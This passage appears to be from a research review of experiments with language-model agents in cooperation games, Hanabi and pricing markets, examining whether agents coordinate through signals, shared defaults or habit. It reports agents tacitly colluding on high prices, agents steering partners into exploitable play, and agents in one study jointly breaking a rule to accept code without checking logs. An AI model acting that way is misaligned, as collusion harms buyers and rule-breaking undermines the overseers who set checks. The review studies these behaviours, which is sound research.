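If an agent responds to a signal because another agent chose it, a random signal that looks similar should have less effect. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Two copies of a model played one of four cooperation games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing a move, each copy saw ten numbers of up to three digits from the other.

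The numbers came from three sources. In one version, the researchers told the agents to send a message made up only of numbers, with no agreed meaning. In another, they told the agents to output random numbers and didn't mention a message. In the third, an ordinary random-number generator supplied the numbers. For each combination of model, game and assigned personalities, the researchers checked whether an agent's choice depended on the most common number in the sequence it received.

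| Source of the numbers | Single-round games | Ten-round games |
|---|---|---|
| Agent told to send a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Agent told to be random | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Random-number generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

The table shows how many combinations had a statistically significant link between the numbers and the agents' choices. About one test in twenty would be significant by chance, so the generator's numbers had no detectable effect, while the agents' own numbers were clearly associated with different choices.

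In single-round games, numbers that an agent had tried to make random were linked to choices as often as deliberate messages were. Models are bad at being random, so their sequences contain patterns. Another copy of the same model may respond to these patterns even if neither copy intended to communicate. An agent's own numbers might also partly explain the link. The second agent wrote its sequence after seeing the first agent's, and both sequences were visible when the agents chose. If the first agent based its choice on its own numbers, that choice would also tend to match the second agent's reply.

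The deliberate messages often repeated numbers from the payoffs. In a game where joint cooperation gave a payoff of 3 and defecting alone gave 5, GPT-4o's most common exchange was a row of 3s from the cooperative agent and a row of 5s from the selfish one. The same message didn't always precede the same move, though. In another game, the cooperative agent sent the same row of 4s in 18 runs and cooperated in only nine of them. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that agents are sensitive to features of each other's numbers, but don't claim that the agents share a code.

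This was also a message channel, though a very narrow one. Unlike a price, the numbers didn't affect anyone's payoff.

### What a hint means in Hanabi

Players in the card game Hanabi share one score, so they have no reason to mislead or exploit each other, and a player who fails to respond to a signal is very unlikely to be refusing. Players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or use a shared token to give a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and identifies every matching card in another player's hand. The team loses a life when someone plays a card that doesn't fit on its stack, and the third such mistake ends the game.

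Taken literally, a hint that a card is red only excludes the other colours. But the partner could have given a different hint, or given this one earlier, so the choice and timing of the hint can convey more. If both players understand that a colour hint means "play this now", the hint also reveals the card's number. Experienced players rely on many conventions like this.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, found a way to measure this extra meaning. For every card played, they calculate the probability $\hat p_i$ that it will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. If $y_i$ is 1 when the play fails and 0 when it succeeds, the convention gap over $N$ plays is

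$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

It is the predicted failure rate minus the actual one.

In their example, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. Eight unseen cards match the hints, including one red 2 and two blue 4s, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8. If players made a hundred plays like this and only ten failed, the gap would be 62.5 minus 10, or 52.5 percentage points.

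Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey nothing about the hidden cards beyond their literal content, and the player relies only on what the game has shown. Every arrangement of the hidden cards that fits the hints is then equally likely, so the literal predictions are right on average. If the shuffle is fair and the player relies only on what the game has shown, a gap that doesn't tend to zero means that the partner's choices conveyed something more, but the player may not have understood it. A partner who always hints at playable cards makes the plays safer than they look, even if the player has never thought about why.

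The gap was 26.2 points among human pairs on an online platform and −0.6 among pairs of simple rule-based programs. A further comparison suggests that people used the extra information. On the same turns, they passed over the card that looked safest from the literal evidence, which would have failed 15.6% of the time, and played cards that failed 5.3% of the time.

How the partner chose hints also mattered. In games between people and three older Hanabi programs, the cards people played had similar chances of failing, from 38% to 41%, based only on what the hints literally said. Actual failure rates ranged from 14.4% to 34.4%, and were further below those chances with the two programs that choose hints by reasoning about intent than with the one that doesn't.

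This is much closer to evidence of communication than anything from the pricing games, because it rests on an exact calculation of what a move conveys without any convention. No pricing experiment has such a baseline. The closest equivalent is the best response to a rival's current price, which accounts only for the move's effect on that round's profit.

### Conventions that agents don't learn

Trained agents can learn conventions without being taught any. In off-belief learning, first-level agents learn to interpret past actions only literally, and agents at each higher level may read more into them. Fukushima and colleagues found that the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

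In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) traced most of the remaining difference between agents and people to a rare kind of hint that points to one card but tells the player about another. Suppose the red stack stands at 1 and a partner points out a red 3. Playing the 3 now would fail, so the player may infer that another card in hand, one that no hint has pointed to, is the red 2. When the hint named a colour, such plays had a gap of 61 points for people and 14 for level-5 agents, which rarely made them.

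But the level-5 agents averaged 24.2 points a game and the people 18.5, so a larger gap doesn't mean better play. The people also belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so they had not worked out each other's meanings from moves alone.

A language model's training data could have included such conventions, but the model would still have to apply them. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with partners they had trained on more than 100,000 games to imitate people. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

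| Player paired with human-like partners | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the conventions described | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Off-belief learning agent | 21.04 | – |
| Another human-like agent | 22.76 | 20.86 |

In the two-player games, describing the conventions nearly doubled DeepSeek-R1's average score, so its difficulty came partly from not having learned the conventions or not recalling them. It still scored zero in at least half of its games. With three players, the description made almost no difference, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the other baselines the researchers trained or tested. It played only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other methods.

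*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) has language models play with each other instead. In a version where the models had to track what the hints implied, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini 11.3. Teams that mixed one Grok 3 Mini with copies of o4-mini seemed to score in between. Conventional reinforcement-learning agents usually do much worse with unfamiliar partners, because each team develops private meanings while it trains.

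Different language models can play together without much loss in score, which suggests that they don't depend on private codes. They may share public conventions, or they may mostly take hints literally, which any partner can do. The modest scores fit the second explanation, but they could also come from ordinary mistakes in tracking cards. Computing the convention gap for these games would help separate the two.

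Hanabi is a demanding test, so a model that scores poorly might still understand a simple price signal. Understanding "I have raised my price, so raise yours" takes one step of inference, whereas the hint about the red 3 takes several. Hanabi is easier in one respect, because players can always trust their partners' intentions, which sellers can't do with competitors.

### Steering a partner that learns

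An agent can also change another's behaviour without being understood. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its moves for their effect on what its partner learns. For example, a shaper in the prisoner's dilemma might always defect after its partner defects, and cooperate with a probability of 0.7 after its partner cooperates. The table gives the long-run average payoffs for the partner's possible habits.

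| Partner's habit | Partner earns | Shaper earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alternate between cooperating and defecting | 1.9 | 2.65 |
| Always cooperate | 2.1 | 3.6 |

A partner that learns from its long-run payoffs will come to cooperate every time, although the shaper exploits it in three rounds out of ten. It only has to learn which habit gives the highest payoff, and it can do this without recognising a threat or an offer, or knowing that it has a partner.

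Researchers have trained agents to find such strategies on their own. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster and colleagues, 2018), each agent accounted for how its behaviour would change the other's next learning step. Pairs of these agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners learned to defect. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the idea to language models that keep training while they play. Models trained this way steered other models into exploitable behaviour in competitive games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and towards better joint outcomes in cooperative games.

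Tran and Yu's tit-for-tat rival had a similar effect on the small model that learned not to undercut it, although the rival followed a fixed rule rather than a plan to teach.

A shaped partner changes over many games, as training updates its parameters or its table. A partner that understands a signal can respond the first time it sees it, and can respond to a similar signal from a stranger. Most of the pricing agents had fixed parameters, so nobody could have shaped them in the usual sense during a run. But their prompts included a growing history and their own notes, and an agent that adapts to these can pick up a habit within one game. Its response to an unfamiliar rival's first costly move is therefore better evidence of understanding than anything it does later.

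## Whether coordination survives a change of model, partner or instructions

In most pricing experiments, both sellers are copies of one model with the same prompt, so they share their defaults as well as any ability to interpret price changes as signals. Changing one seller can help distinguish signaling from other causes of high prices. If the agents coordinate by signals, prices should stay high with an unfamiliar partner, as long as that partner can also interpret price changes. If they rely on shared defaults, coordination should weaken when the sellers use different models. If each seller prices high out of habit, it should keep doing so with any partner.

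The predictions overlap somewhat. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share some defaults. A habit can also include following the cheapest rival, so a seller acting out of habit can still set a price that depends on its partner. Copies of one model don't always share a convention either. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two copies with different roles in a game often settled on different conventions, although each described its own as the natural one. The agents also knew of a safe strategy that would have revealed the missing information for a penalty, but they tended to avoid it. Sellers with the same reluctance would seldom give up profit to signal through their prices.

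Small models in the prisoner's dilemma fit the habit prediction best. Most of the ones Gao and Raffo tested cooperated at high rates whether their partners were fixed or shuffled.

### Differences in patience, data and size

The experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* change one seller at a time in the two-seller logit market. Most agents use a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The prompt gives each agent a discount factor of 0.95 for a patient seller or 0 for a short-sighted one. A run ends when the two prices have stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran each condition ten times and repeated some conditions five times with GPT-5-mini.

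| Sellers | Average price, DeepSeek agents | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both patient, one can't see the other's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Both patient, 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | – |

Patient DeepSeek agents charged 22% more than the Nash price of 1.47, and short-sighted ones charged the Nash price. This is better evidence that high prices depend on concern for the future than the result from Fish and colleagues, who found almost no change when their prompt expressed a vague preference for earlier profits. But GPT-5-mini's results suggest that the instruction does more than change how much agents value later profits. Its short-sighted sellers undercut each other and charged barely more than their cost of 1, which did not maximise their current profit.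 A seller facing a rival at 1.05 could more than triple its profit for the round by raising its price to 1.33.

Pairs with one short-sighted seller charged 10% more than the Nash price, although in theory such a seller should bring the price down to that level, because no threat of later losses can deter it. In one example from the study, the patient seller settled at 1.65 and the short-sighted one at 1.60. According to the demand formula, the short-sighted seller was earning within 1% of the most it could in a round against a price of 1.65. The patient seller gave up a little over 5% of its profit by not undercutting, but both earned more than they would have at the Nash price. So prices can stay moderately high when one seller tolerates a slightly cheaper rival, even if the rival has no reason to keep an agreement.

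The study's model explains the effect of missing data by the difficulty of detecting price cuts. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a seller notices when its rival undercuts it. The rival then has a reason to keep to the high price if its discount factor is at least

$$\bar\delta = \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^C+\rho\,(\pi^C-\pi^N)} ,$$

where $\pi^D$ is the profit from undercutting once, $\pi^C$ the profit from keeping to the high price, and $\pi^N$ the Nash profit. A lower $\rho$ raises the threshold. But with the logit market's profits of 0.412, 0.337 and 0.223, a discount factor of 0.95 is enough as long as the seller notices about one cut in thirty. A seller could also notice a cut without seeing any prices. If both charged 1.92 and one cut its price to 1.66, the other's share of buyers would drop from 37% to 22%.

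Missed offers are therefore a more plausible explanation than missed price cuts. In one run, the seller without price data stayed at 1.60. The other tried 1.65, got no response, and later settled at 1.55. This fits the view that agents need to see each other's moves to coordinate, as does the fall in prices when Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's price. However, the seller without price data also held its price above the Nash level, which looks more like a habit than coordination.

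With GPT-5-mini, differences between the sellers lowered prices but probably raised profits, because they brought prices closer to the monopoly price of about 1.92. The identical patient sellers charged more than that, 2.31 on average. If both charged 2.31, each would earn 0.239, for a collusion index of only 0.14. The index would be 0.83 at the average prices for pairs that differed in data, and 0.97 at those for pairs that differed in patience.

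Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version hardly changed the final price, although the sellers took an average of 458 rounds, rather than 195, to meet the stopping rule. The researchers describe the larger model as the leader because it changed its price less often. But in their example the smaller model charged more early on and at the end, when its price was about 1.80 and the larger model's was 1.75. At those prices the larger model earned about 15% more. Both models belong to the same family and learned from DeepSeek-R1, so coordination that relies on shared defaults could easily survive this change of partner.

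A Q-learner was a much less compatible partner. The researchers trained pairs of Q-learners together, then had one compete with a language model. Over ten runs, the lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner's table was frozen and 1.58 when it kept learning. In one run, the language model's notes included a plan to hold 1.59 to encourage cooperation, but it dropped to 1.51 after the Q-learner undercut it. This fits the signal view, in which coordination fails if a partner can't interpret an offer to cooperate. It is evidence against a fixed habit of holding a high price, but is consistent with a habit of following rivals to lower prices. The Q-learner may also have been a poor partner for any seller, since Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learners that have settled on a strategy with one partner do badly when matched with each other in new pairs.

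### More sellers

The fragility experiments also varied the number of patient sellers. The researchers compared every price with the two-seller Nash price, although the Nash price falls as sellers are added. The next table instead uses benchmarks calculated from the demand formula for each group size.

| Sellers | Final price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
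| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

With three sellers, the price reached the monopoly level of 2.00 exactly, but the sellers may have settled on 2.00 as a focal point because it is the most obvious round number nearby. None of the runs with five sellers met the stopping rule, and the price shown for them is the average of the lowest final prices. Even so, that price was about a quarter of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The sharp drop in price beyond three sellers resembles the pattern among people.

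Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with larger groups of three to eight agents. Each agent had the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. With a private message channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

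Anthropic calls this collusion, but its account doesn't give the prices from the version without messages, and competitive sellers with equal costs would also charge matching prices. The same account offers a simple alternative explanation, that agents built on the same model tend to act alike. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a branch of their code.

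### Models from different companies

A proper test of shared defaults requires sellers that run on models from different companies. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, with 15 runs for each pair under each set of rules. Each firm chose how much of two products to make, and each product's price fell as the firms' combined output of it rose. The agents saw past prices, quantities and profits but could not exchange messages.

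The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 on how far the firms had divided the products between them, compared with the Nash outcome. The score combines how much each firm specialised with how concentrated production of each product became.

| Firms | No rules | Written prohibition | Fines and suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| 2 GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
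| 2 Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Without rules, the mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and the identical pairs 2.98. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that mixing models disrupts coordination.

This agrees with the fragility experiments better than it may seem, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only the language model and kept the goals and information the same. The fragility experiments lowered prices by changing one seller's goals or information, or by replacing that seller with a Q-learner, but switching to a smaller language model had little effect.

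Their market also makes it easy for firms to divide the products. It comes from an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which each firm makes one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs are reversed. With that experiment's demand settings, each firm in the Nash equilibrium makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it earns 1,800 a round at the most profitable output of 60 units.

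Each firm can therefore tell from the costs which product to take, without either proposing a division. An agent that habitually makes mostly what it can make cheaply would behave much the same with any partner. In the logit market, by contrast, identical sellers have no obvious roles and have to find a common price.

The score measures how the agents divide the products, not the price buyers pay. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At those quantities, the price would be 57.50, below the Nash price of 63.33, yet the market would get the maximum score of 4. A high score that persists when the model changes is therefore weaker evidence of a cartel than a high price would be.

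The choice of models matters more when sellers have identical costs, since profits in Lee's mixed markets ranged from nearly the full monopoly level to below the Nash level.

### Replacing a partner midway

None of these pricing experiments replaces a seller after a high price has formed. Cahyono (2026) tested replacement in *Sticky Collusion*, using a different task in which the agents could exchange short messages. Two agents checked each other's work on computer code and earned points for correct verdicts. The rules allowed them to accept work only after seeing a complete log, which was always too long to send. Once a pair had started accepting work anyway, Cahyono replaced one agent with a newcomer that had no memory of this.

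While the reward continued, agents paired with a newcomer model from another company resumed breaking the rule together within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. But the newcomers always began by following the rule, and those Cahyono tested after the reward stopped never broke it. The newcomers seem to have learned mainly from the reward, so the quick recovery doesn't show that they understood their partner.

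Cahyono also tried a pricing market with GPT-6-Luna, but couldn't use it to test persistence because new agents didn't price competitively by default. This fits the view that some agents set high prices from the start instead of reaching them with a partner.

### Whether newer models cooperate more

If coordination depended on understanding other players, more capable models might coordinate better. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models played copies of themselves, one another, and simple programs such as tit-for-tat. The models' coordination scores all fell between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas.

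Newer models did not consistently cooperate more. The cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3, while that of OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so OpenAI's decline may be limited to its small models. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its smaller Haiku models about 40%. Which company made a model was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability.

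Cooperation in these games also does not predict pricing well. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, but four copies of it charged well above the monopoly price in Lee's markets. GPT-5 Mini rarely cooperated either, yet patient pairs of it charged 2.31 in the fragility experiments. A general willingness to cooperate therefore probably does not explain those prices.

The final round of a ten-round game gives better evidence of foresight, because a defection there can't be punished later. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 57% of final rounds. A habit of cooperating wouldn't stop exactly in the last round, so Gemini 3 Pro must have used the number of remaining rounds. But it could do that without interpreting its partner's moves. GPT-5.2's price matching,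 which weakened when only current profit counted, is closer to evidence that a model connects a partner's move with its own future profit.

### Prompts optimised for profit

Companies can also improve an agent's instructions automatically. Tian (2026) did this for pairs of pricing agents in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*. After each set of simulated markets, another language model read both sellers' records and revised the general advice in their prompt. Tian told it not to include specific prices or turn the advice into a secret channel between the sellers.

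The sellers already charged more than the Nash price before any revision to their advice. Three revisions didn't significantly change their total profit, but they made prices steadier and brought each seller's profit closer to the monopoly level. That improvement was statistically significant after the third revision (p = 0.03). The revised advice recommended keeping a stable discount relative to the other seller, avoiding ties, and learning the market's limits. It also worked in markets with different demand that the optimiser had not seen.

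The result shows that agents can carry a stabilising rule into a new market, but not that they can use it with an unfamiliar partner. The optimiser wrote the advice after seeing both sides, and both sellers always had the same advice, so they effectively shared a convention. A harder test would pair a seller that has this advice with one that doesn't, or with one whose advice came from a separate optimisation.

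### Telling agents not to collude

Wording may be able to prevent high prices as well as stabilise them. In the fragility study, GPT-5-mini agents were told to avoid collusion but not how. The average price for two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, well below the Nash price and close to cost. At that price, sellers earn about a tenth of their Nash profit, which is closer to a price war than to ordinary competition. When one seller couldn't see its rival's prices, the average stayed at 1.44, near the Nash price. This suggests that the instruction mainly led agents to undercut prices they could see.

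Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave their agents a longer prohibition, which banned collusion, market division, restricting output to raise prices, and coordinating through "implicit signaling". It barely lowered the average score, from 3.10 to 3.02, and the score for pairs of GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

The same model followed one instruction and seemingly ignored the other, so its general obedience can't explain the difference. The task is a more likely explanation. A seller that wants to avoid the appearance of collusion can lower its price, but a firm told not to divide the market has to make more of the product that is more expensive for it to produce. The prohibition also included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit, which favours specialising in the product it can make more cheaply. Neither group of researchers tested the other's wording in its own market,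 so the wording could also be responsible.

Enforcement worked better than the written prohibition. In the third version of the two-product market, a program checked for signs of market division and could warn a firm, take 35% to 100% of its profits, or suspend it. The average score fell to 1.82, and the share of runs with the highest score fell from 50% to 6%. The program penalised specialisation and concentration, which the score also measures, so firms could lower their scores by avoiding fines, even without understanding what collusion was.

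A September 2026 study, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compares a warning in the prompt with two other remedies in the logit market. It uses DeepSeek-V3.1 with the prompts from Fish and colleagues. Before any remedy, 76% of runs with the profit prompt ended above the Nash price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. The warning lowered prices, but they stayed above the Nash level.

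Charging sellers for the damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to that level and removed the significant difference between the two prompts. The idea comes from a 2005 model by Harrington, in which a fixed fine doesn't change a cartel's long-run price but damages that grow with the overcharge do. The charge makes high prices less profitable whether sellers reach them by signals, defaults or habits, so this result doesn't favour any of the three explanations.

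The strongest remedy was adding a seller that set its prices at random. With this seller present, the agents charged less than the Nash price for a market that includes it. A random seller might disrupt signalling, but that alone would not explain prices below the Nash price, because each agent could have earned more by responding only to current demand. The agents may have been following or undercutting the random seller's low prices, even though those prices signalled nothing.
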